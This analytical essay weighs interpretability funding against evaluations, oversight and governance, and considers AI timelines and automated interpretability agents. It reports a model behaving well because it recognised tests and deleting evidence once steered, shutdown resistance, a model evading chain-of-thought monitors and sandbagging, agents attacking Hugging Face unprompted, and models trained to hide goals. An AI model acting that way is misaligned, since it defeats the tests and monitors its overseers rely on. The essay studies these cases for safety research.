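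## Whether interpretability replaces other safety work or makes it better

If interpretability changes how much good other safety work does, a funder who judges it only by its own results will misjudge it. Two activities are complements when doing more of one raises the marginal value of the other, and substitutes when it lowers that value. An interpretability method that makes safety tests more trustworthy complements testing, while one that finds the same faults as the tests substitutes for it.

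Suppose another $1 million would do 2 units of good if spent on evaluations and 1 unit if spent on interpretability, counting only what interpretability finds by itself. If existing evaluations do 50 units of good and the interpretability work makes them 4 per cent more informative, it adds another 2 units, for a total of 3, and becomes the better grant. If it doesn't improve the evaluations, and they would have caught half of its findings anyway, it adds only half a unit.

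The earlier rule assumed the fields were independent and gave interpretability 20 per cent of the portfolio, from weights of 2, 3, 3 and 2. Let x be interpretability's resources and y those of evaluations, and add a term c log x log y to the total good. The next unit of resources then adds (2 + c log y)/x to the total if it goes to interpretability and (3 + c log x)/y if it goes to evaluations. If c is positive, both weights rise. If each rises by 0.5, interpretability's share grows from 20 to 23 per cent and that of evaluations from 30 to 32. If each falls by 0.5, the shares are 17 and 28 per cent. So if interpretability improves evaluations, both should get a larger share, and oversight and governance should get less.

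### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model has been leaking its company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is due, but the model could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of the scenarios, compared with about 11 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked over 80 per cent of the time that it seemed to be in a test.

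Discarding those runs is not enough if the model can recognise a test without saying so. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that had strengthened most on the tests for misalignment. On the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so they could not simply reflect what the model had written about being tested.

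They then steered against this recognition, using ten SAE features and four directions from pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting the difference between the two sets of activations should make a scenario seem more real to the model. Steering against each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. In some cases it also made the model misbehave. The rate was between 0 and 5 per cent of scenarios for most directions, and 8 or 9 per cent at most. Subtracting ten random features of the same size caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was probably not the only cause.

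Recognising tests seems to explain only part of the model's good behaviour. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement over earlier models to this recognition, and the other tests support this. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always remarked on the test and never misbehaved. Steering to suppress the recognition raised its misbehaviour to a few per cent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40 per cent of the time. In a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero under steering. However, steering may have removed only some of the recognition, in which case these figures understate the effect of recognition.

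Other flaws could have exaggerated the effect. The directions might combine recognition of tests with ethical concern, so that subtracting them weakened both. The researchers think this unlikely, since the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the leaking scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which models rarely do when they misbehave without steering. The researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that left the text coherent. In an earlier version of the model, the features only weakly predicted which unsteered runs would go wrong.

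Researchers can check the method on models that are known to behave differently in tests than elsewhere, because they then know what successful steering should reveal. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training such models for a similar project.

Even with these doubts, the audit clearly shows interpretability and behavioural tests complementing each other. Anthropic needed the honeypots to have a result to examine with steering, and it could not have interpreted the model's perfect score on them without steering. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, told Anthropic that it could not rule out that the low deception rates it measured were partly due to the model recognising the tests, Fortune (2025) reported. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, Anthropic withheld the full results of its tests for blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explained, in a passage quoted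 by the programmer Simon Willison, that the model often recognised these scenarios and that it did not trust the results. When tests fail in this way, repairing them may be more useful than writing more of the same kind.

More realistic tests might achieve the same thing without interpretability. Anthropic considers them essential, because even perfectly understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not show how it behaves in real use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects greater realism to help for a while, then fail as models learn to recognise even realistic tests. The problem has continued since the audit. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

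The method was also simple. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that researchers could steer the model with the difference between a single pair of prompts, and that attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing. SAEs did help show that recognition had grown during training, so more elaborate tools had some use. But the case mainly supports pragmatic work, and it is little evidence on whether complete reverse-engineering would improve evaluations.

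### When reading the model's reasoning was enough

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage a mechanism for shutting them down. Many people saw this as a possible sign of self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team investigated the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining the model's activations.

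The model solved maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and entered a command to get each new problem. On its third request, a message warned that the next request would shut down the machine. The model could then not submit its answers, so it had two conflicting instructions. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would trigger the shutdown, so even saving its work first counted as a failure.

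| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the third request | 7% |
| That it might receive a shutdown message and must allow it | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The team found the explanation in the model's chain of thought. When the model disobeyed the advance instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. The team tested this explanation by changing the prompt. It also asked the model to shut down after the model had submitted its answers, and the model always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs with the clearest instructions.

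Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions did not completely remove the behaviour. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording and also found it less effective. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and confirms that small differences in wording matter. Both groups' results make a strong drive for self-preservation less likely but don't rule out a weak one.

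A reader of the Google DeepMind study objected that the instructions might only have covered up the problem. A model could work out that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and still obey when explicitly told to shut down. One of the researchers replied that the model trying to finish its current task explained everything they had seen, so the experiment no longer gave much evidence of a more general drive. Changing the prompt can show what overrides the model's reasoning, but it reveals less about how strong that reasoning would be in situations no instruction covers. Evidence from the model's internals might help there.

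For the team's question, though, the simpler methods were a good substitute for studying activations. They worked because the model wrote down its reasons and the researchers could test those reasons by changing its instructions. In a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, the model wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

### Whether good evaluations need interpretability

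In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that good safety evaluations will probably need interpretability, because testing for deception means catching a capable model that is trying to pass, which may be harder than preventing the deception. He is less worried about tests of what a model can do. If developers train a model directly on a task, hiding its ability lowers its score, so training pushes it to perform better. But a model that only pretends to be well-behaved already scores well, so training does little to change it.

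Hubinger would therefore also test whether developers understand what sort of model they have made and why it turned out that way. The required level of understanding would rise with the model's capabilities. He wants to keep behavioural tests, and he explicitly does not ask for a standard based only on mechanistic interpretability. Developers could use any method that produced enough understanding.

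The difficulty is that nobody knows how to prove such understanding. Hubinger considers several possible tests and finds flaws in each:

- Researchers could check whether a proposed explanation accounts for a model's behaviour, but one existing method would accept the useless explanation that every part of the model matters.
- Researchers could try to find differences that someone has planted in a set of models, but this tests their tools more than their understanding of a particular model.
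- Developers could predict how their model will behave in new situations, but they might do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one.

He later suggested at least requiring developers to explain each failure after it happened. This would be more practical, but the explanation would come too late if the first serious failure were catastrophic.

If Hubinger is right, some evaluations nearly require interpretability, so it becomes more valuable as they do. But this applies mainly to tests for deception and other hidden intentions. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may work without interpretability. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports a weaker version of his claim, since interpretability made one set of tests more informative but left Anthropic far from fully understanding the model.

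### What a supervisor could learn from a model's internals

When two models debate, an internal signal could give the judge new information, such as evidence that a debater represents its own claim as false. This would be most useful when both sides' arguments sound equally good.

Supervisors could also use interpretability signals to decide what to check. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 pieces of work, of which 200 contain deliberate sabotage, and people can check only 650. If they choose at random, they will check about 13 of the sabotaged pieces. Now suppose a probe flags 80 per cent of the sabotaged pieces and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 650 pieces in total, of which 160 are sabotaged, so by checking those instead, people would cover about 12 times as much sabotage. These figures are invented, but they show how interpretability and oversight research can complement each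 other. The flags are useful only if supervisors can recognise sabotage, and oversight research tries to help them do that.

Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives scalable oversight and interpretability different jobs in one plan. Scalable oversight would help ensure that an AI system follows instructions in situations where mistakes are safe. Interpretability is one of several ways to make systems more transparent, which would help people find out whether the system was only pretending to follow instructions. Success at either job would be worth much less if the other went undone.

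Google DeepMind's team sees further uses for interpretability in oversight, such as showing researchers what a training method changed inside a model. But it warns that methods which use internal signals to influence training stop working if the training optimizes against them strongly enough. If a supervisor rewards a model when a probe classifies it as honest, the probe may therefore stop providing useful information. The team also notes that developers can often get the result they want by improving the training data, so internal methods have to work better than that simpler alternative.

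### Evidence for rules or a pause

A government deciding whether to restrict a model after a dangerous incident needs to know why the incident happened. If the model put a security flaw into important code because it was confused, the developer might fix this with better instructions or more training. If it was trying to escape oversight, the same action could justify stopping its use. Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability research that could tell these cases apart would be valuable even to people who want AI progress to slow or pause, because strong evidence would help others respond properly to a warning, though it would not be enough on its own.

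The same research could also weaken the case for a pause, so pause advocates who fund interpretability should expect some results to go against them. The shutdown study, for example, made a frightening behaviour look more like an accident caused by unclear instructions. Such findings are still useful to governance, because false alarms waste political support that regulators may need later.

Interpretability is better suited to showing that a model is dangerous than to showing that it is safe. One well-supported explanation of a harmful act can be enough to justify action, but finding nothing may mean only that the researchers missed something. A law requiring developers to prove from a model's internals that it could not deceive anyone would therefore amount to a ban, because present methods cannot provide that proof. It would be more practical to require developers to examine the internals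 and disclose what they find. Anthropic recommends making such audits a standard part of testing before release, though it has an interest in this because it already has the staff and tools to do them.

Hubinger thinks a requirement to understand powerful models would appeal to the public, because other industries normally cannot sell dangerous products they do not understand. He also worries that governments could adopt a weak test that becomes synonymous with safety, leaving developers no reason to do more. His worry is about behavioural tests, but an audit of a model's internals could have the same effect if a clean result counted as a pass.

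Governance can make interpretability more valuable. For example, a law could give outside researchers the access they need to check a company's findings about a model's internals. But much of governance, such as rules for reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers, does not depend on interpretability. Interpretability therefore probably complements governance less than it complements tests for deception.

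### A second imperfect check

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but should still be part of a mixed portfolio. He had once thought it the only realistic route to very reliable safeguards. He came to think people were holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which also has serious problems. Its tools miss things, and a capable model might learn to hide its internal reasoning from them. He doubted that either approach could make superintelligent systems safe with high confidence, but he thought both could help with the less powerful systems that come first.

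Nanda's case for the portfolio is that an unreliable method still helps if it catches some failures that the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and a check of internals misses 50 per cent. If the errors are independent, only 10 per cent get past both. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, the figure stays at 20 per cent. The argument works only if the errors are at least partly independent. Nanda finds this plausible because the methods work differently, but he does not measure how independent the errors are.

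In the Sonnet 4.5 case, steering made the tests more informative, whereas here the internal check is a separate safeguard that partly substitutes for the tests. If better tests missed only 10 per cent of dangerous models, the same check would catch another 5 per cent of all dangerous models, instead of 10 per cent. The check therefore becomes less valuable as other safeguards improve.

Nanda thought that simpler methods, such as monitoring a model's chain of thought, probably offered easier gains for the less powerful systems that come first.

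### If the chain of thought reveals less

By September 2026, the chain of thought had become less dependable as evidence in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

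Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in the chain of thought, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But if those flags depended partly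 on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be due to Astra leaving reasoning out of it.

OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. This makes the internal check in the earlier example more valuable. An independent internal check that misses half of dangerous behaviour will catch another 10 per cent of it if reading the chain of thought misses 20 per cent, and another 20 per cent if reading misses 40 per cent. Suppose this use accounts for a quarter of interpretability's weight of 2. Doubling its value would raise the weight to 2.5, and interpretability's share of the portfolio from 20 to 24 per cent.

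If models' chains of thought became less revealing, some interpretability research would lose value, because pragmatic researchers also rely on them. The Google DeepMind team might not have explained shutdown resistance so easily. It could still have changed the prompt and watched what the model did, but with fewer clues about what to change. Researchers who use a probe to decide which chains of thought to read would also learn less from each one.

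Some of the extra money should go to work other than interpretability. Developers could also write more realistic tests, restrict what models can do, or change their training to keep the chain of thought readable. Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability researchers could help keep it readable by finding better ways to measure readability and working out what damages it. If that worked, reading the chain of thought would again be an easy alternative to much of the work on internals.

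## How AI timelines change the case

Interpretability research takes years, and AI developers are not waiting for it, so how much money it deserves depends on timelines, the estimates of how soon AI systems will reach a specified, very high level of capability. People often cite short timelines as a reason to spend more on interpretability now, but they are also a reason to fund other work instead.

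### The race and the 2027 goal

In April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability needed to move faster. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie, seeks power or has flaws that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, adjust its training and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after prescribing a drug. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability getting this far within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he found it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

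By Amodei's own figures, the scan would probably arrive after powerful AI. Five years from April 2025 is April 2030, more than two years after the end of 2027. He hoped that export controls on chips would keep China a year or two behind, so that the United States and its allies could use part of their lead to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. Without a lead, he expected geopolitical pressure to rule out any slowdown. But even a two-year delay from the end of 2027 would last only until the end of 2029, a few months before the scan is due. His plan works only if the scan comes early, powerful AI comes late, or an unfinished scan is good enough.

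Amodei also gave a nearer goal, which was for Anthropic to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He did not define "reliably" or "most". Researchers could test progress toward this goal by training models to misbehave in known ways, then counting how many of the problems the tools find and how many false alarms they raise.

Anthropic has since set goals for using interpretability, which is easier than showing that it detects most problems. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, the company set a target of 1 October for incorporating interpretability findings into its alignment assessments and validating its methods on intentionally misaligned models. In its October update, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards featured evidence from interpretability, and that it had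 used misaligned models to test its arguments about alignment, though less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal in its current form while it considers which alignment goals are most effective.

Neither version of the roadmap mentions the 2027 detection goal. A company can include interpretability in every system card without knowing what share of problems its tools miss. Tests on misaligned models could measure that share, but that part of the work fell short. Anthropic may still reach its goal, but outsiders can't tell from the roadmap whether it is on track.

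### When extra money makes a difference

Amodei's premises also support the opposite conclusion. If powerful AI is two years away and the scan is at least five years away, more money for the scan will not make it ready in time, and a funder should pay for whatever works now.

A simple model shows when each conclusion holds. Suppose a reliable scan is equally likely to be ready at any time from 5 to 10 years from now, and extra investment would change this range to 4 to 8 years. If powerful AI arrives in t years, the chance that the scan is ready by then is (t − 5)/5 without the extra investment and (t − 4)/4 with it, where results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. The 5-to-10-year range is Amodei's, but the even spread and the effect of the investment are invented.

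| Years until powerful AI | Chance of being ready | With extra investment | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 25% | 25 |
| 7 | 40% | 75% | 35 |
| 8 | 60% | 100% | 40 |
| 9 | 80% | 100% | 20 |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Extra money matters most if powerful AI arrives in four to ten years. It makes no difference if AI arrives sooner, because the scan would be late even with the money, or later, because the scan would be ready without it.

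Developers also need time to act on what they find. If they need a year to retrain a model and scan it again, their chance of being ready for powerful AI in seven years is 20 per cent, or 50 per cent with the extra investment. Amodei warns against rushing this stage. He thinks developers should keep the scan as a separate test, because consulting it too often during training would make a good result less meaningful.

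Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so a funder has to average over the possible dates. Suppose it will arrive in either two years or seven, and that spending a given sum on evaluations would do as much good as 10 points of readiness in either case. Spending the same sum on interpretability would add 35 points in the seven-year case and none in the two-year case. Interpretability is then the better investment unless the chance of the two-year case is above 71 per cent, so a funder can be right to pay for it even if they think it will probably come too late.

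Short timelines weaken the case for some alternatives to interpretability too. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying in 2026 that passing laws can take time while AI advances very quickly. Mathematical work on debate may also be slow to reach practice. Short timelines mainly favour tests and safeguards that developers can apply to their next model. These include some interpretability methods, such as the probes that Google DeepMind already uses in Gemini.

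### Partial progress and quicker work

The table assumes that the scan is useless until it is finished. But Amodei says the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance lets people diagnose more of a model's problems.

Suppose instead that the scan improves steadily until it matures, and that a half-finished scan does half as much good as a finished one. If powerful AI arrives in two years, the scan will on average do 28 per cent of the good that a finished one would, or 35 per cent with the extra investment. At five years the figures are 69 and 84 per cent, and at seven years they are 90 and 98 per cent. Under this assumption, the extra investment has some value even at short timelines, and it matters most if powerful AI is between four and five years away. At seven years it matters less than under the previous assumption, because a nearly finished scan already does most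 of the good.

This version suits pragmatic work better than ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic did not need a full account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to steer it away from recognising tests. But half an account is much less useful for ruling out hidden failures. If a half-finished scan is only a quarter as useful as a finished one, the figures at two years fall to 8 per cent and 12.5 per cent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that AI timelines are a reason to change methods within the field. Because powerful AI may be fairly close, the team considers task-driven work the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability. It also expects that if the first truly dangerous systems come soon, they will roughly resemble today's language models, so methods that work now would have a fair chance of working on them.

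If future AI systems turn out to be very different from today's, almost all empirical safety research loses value, including most evaluations. The team accepts that foundational science might look better in that case, but doubts that anyone can tell which findings would carry over. It suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different designs, such as superposition.

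Richard Ngo objects to judging research by what it will achieve within ten years. He thinks such deadlines create a sense of scarcity that pushes researchers away from deep questions. He also worries that the next generation of safety researchers will give up on understanding intelligence at a fundamental level before they know what they are giving up.

Whether a funder should share this worry depends partly on her timelines. Suppose a pragmatic project does 10 units of good whenever powerful AI arrives, and a deep scientific project does 60 units, but only if powerful AI is more than ten years away. The deep project is better if the chance of a wait that long is above one in six. In February 2026, Amodei gave a 90 per cent chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. That leaves a 10 per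 cent chance of a longer wait, which gives the deep project an expected value of 6 units. If the chance were one in three, the expected value would be 20.

Ngo could reply that deep science sometimes produces useful results sooner than planned, and that the benefits could be far larger than 60 units. This is possible, but a funder with short timelines would need a reason to expect an early breakthrough.

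### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts moved in both directions within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In December 2025 it moved its dates about four years later. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's new model gave May 2031 as a typical date for AI that develops software almost autonomously, and July 2034 for AI far beyond human intelligence. The new model gave more weight to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

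Amodei's forecasts stayed short. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* quotes his estimate that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had roughly matched his expectations, "plus or minus a year or two". But an error of that size matters a great deal for interpretability, because it is as large as the lead over China that he hoped to use for that research.

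In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

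Many forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, then shortened their timelines. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, but he would be surprised if developers had nothing close to it by the end of 2028, unless someone deliberately slowed them down. Anthropic considers it plausible that its own systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

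In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is sceptical of benchmark trends because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than those trends suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could finish with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

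This objection applies to METR's estimate, which is based partly on an index of benchmark scores. But METR studied Anthropic from the inside, while Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Benchmark progress could have doubled at one company while practical work improved slowly at another. A few months of OpenAI data are also a weak basis for a long-term trend.

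These disagreements greatly affect the readiness calculation. Amodei's 5 to 10 years, counted from April 2025, run from April 2030 to April 2035. If the scan is useless until finished, its chance of being ready for powerful AI is zero at the end of 2028, 22 per cent in May 2031 and 85 per cent in July 2034. If the extra investment had begun in April 2025, those chances would be 0, 52 and 100 per cent. The investment would therefore add 30 percentage points if the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast for automated software development was right, and nothing if powerful AI arrives when Mowshowitz expects.

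Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback should things take longer. A funder could apply this to interpretability by paying mainly for methods that might work on next year's models, while funding enough slower research to expand later. She should also be wary of changing plans with each new forecast. A doctoral student who chose a slow project in December 2025, when superintelligence seemed likely to arrive around 2034, would have had less than a year of training before the forecasts shortened again.

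### What slowing AI down would change

In April 2025, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down to deal with risks, even within democratic countries. He compared trying to slow them down to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought a slowdown might just be possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and he saw interpretability as the most likely source of that evidence.

By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown, but the evidence he cited did not come from interpretability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. AI's growing role in building AI has made progress much faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in which nobody had asked them to attack it. The agents' behaviour was alarming enough without a scan of their internals. This weakens his earlier argument that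 interpretability could supply the evidence for a slowdown, though it may still help to explain such incidents or to find dangers that have not yet shown in behaviour.

Amodei proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinated limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to show the problems that mattered, but he argues that today's models offer far more to learn from. According to The Indian Express, he thinks the time could be used for interpretability, as well as better operations, alignment and testing. Researchers would therefore still have to divide the extra time between interpretability and this other work.

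In the version of the model where partial progress counts, a delay makes extra investment more valuable at short timelines. If powerful AI is two years away, the extra investment raises the scan's value from 28 to 35 per cent of a finished scan's value. If a slowdown adds two years, the same investment raises it from 55 to 69 per cent, which is twice the gain. A funder who expects a long slowdown soon should therefore put more into interpretability, including some of its slower projects.

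The slowdowns now proposed are much shorter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

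In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. These figures are midpoints of very wide ranges.

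A five-month delay would raise the scan's value at two years from 28 to 34 per cent, almost as much as the extra investment would. A delay that short would help work that is already close to use, but it would not give ambitious reverse-engineering the years it needs. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement. A slowdown of that length would help slow research much more than a five-month delay would.

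Such an agreement did not seem close when Amodei made his first proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China reacted with hostility. The United States has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is useful but falls far short of a limit on development.

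The form of a slowdown matters as well as its length. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has suggested pacing development by a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Neither rule requires anyone to look inside a model, so both would give interpretability researchers more time without creating new demand for their work.

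If a rule held back a powerful model until its developer had shown it was safe, evidence from inside the model could decide whether the company was allowed to proceed. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to fund interpretability themselves, and an equally strong reason to favour methods that give reassuring results. That would strengthen the case for philanthropists to pay for independent checks instead. Embedded evaluators might carry out some of these checks, but Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

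## Whether automated interpretability agents favour investing now or later

AI systems already do some of the research that makes AI more capable, which is one reason forecasts of powerful AI shortened in 2026. Similar systems can do interpretability research. If they will soon do it well for a few dollars an hour, a funder might get more for her money by waiting. But to do it well, they may first need people to build tools and tests, in which case she should spend some of her money now.

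### How an interpretability agent works

An interpretability agent is an AI system that investigates another model, using tools to form and test hypotheses about it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a known circuit does. In one task, the model under study has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent receives the model, 20 prompts of this kind and a list of the components involved. It takes one component at a time and repeats three steps:

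1. It reads the results of its previous experiments.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments, which a separate program runs.

One of the agent's tools shows which earlier words a component draws on. Another, activation patching, replaces a component's output with the output it produced for a different prompt. If the model's answer changes, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The agent can also write its own prompts. To test whether a component responds specifically to giving, it tried other verbs and replaced Mary and John with a company and its client. After four or five rounds on average, it reports a short description of the component with supporting evidence.

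The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with those that human experts had published for six tasks, but so did Claude's explanations when it received a fixed set of results and had to answer in one go. The comparison with experts is also hard to interpret because Claude could recite the published analysis of the Mary and John circuit from memory, and in other tasks it could guess a plausible answer without running any experiments. When Haklay and colleagues replaced more and more of the experimental results with noise, accuracy on the Mary and John circuit eventually fell sharply, so the agent was not relying on memory alone.

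Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the problem of memorisation by using 84 small circuits built from known programs, for tasks such as counting and sorting. The best of four models classified components into five types with 79 per cent accuracy, and the best at describing the whole task was right 83 per cent of the time. Detailed descriptions of the components were much worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but went wrong when testing them. Some test plans were incomplete, and only 52 per cent of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

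### From labelling features to auditing models

These agents grew out of simpler tools that label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE produces far more features than people can label, so researchers have a language model label each feature by describing what the texts that activate it have in common. Delphi, a widely used tool for this, then scores each label by whether a model can use it to predict which sentences and tokens activate the feature.

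Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for 50 features and found that 19 (38 per cent) were inadequate. Delphi labelled one feature "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could test its labels, for example by writing sentences that should not activate the feature and checking that they didn't. On 27 features, the agent scored 82 per cent, Delphi 84 and human experts 68.

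The experts probably did worse because the score penalises careful answers. Delphi labelled one feature "so far", and that label scored 97.5 per cent at predicting which sentences activate the feature. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. The agent learned to write what the score rewarded, and on one feature it tested four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording its answer for a gain of 2 per cent. The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) search for features as well as explain them.

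In July 2025, Anthropic described three agents that audit whole models:

- An investigator, which could chat with a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, had to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into it. One agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, often because it settled on an early hypothesis and stuck to it. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent.
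- A second agent wrote behavioural tests for a trait that a researcher named. In 88 per cent of runs, its test could tell a model with the trait from one without it.
- A third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic used the hidden-goal game both to develop the investigator and to test it, so the 42 per cent may be flattering.

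*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) is a larger test that uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. The investigator could make up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded about 37 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and more than 50 per cent of the time with the best tools, which used a second AI system to generate a wide range of prompts and did not look inside the model.

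Interpretability tools gave mixed results. The best was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, it raised the agent's success rate at identifying a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent, but elsewhere its answers were often too vague to help. Some tools exposed the hidden behaviour when researchers tested them alone but helped the agent little, because it either used them a few times and went back to chatting with the model or failed to pick out the important evidence. Barez and colleagues report another study in which activation oracles gave agents no clear advantage.

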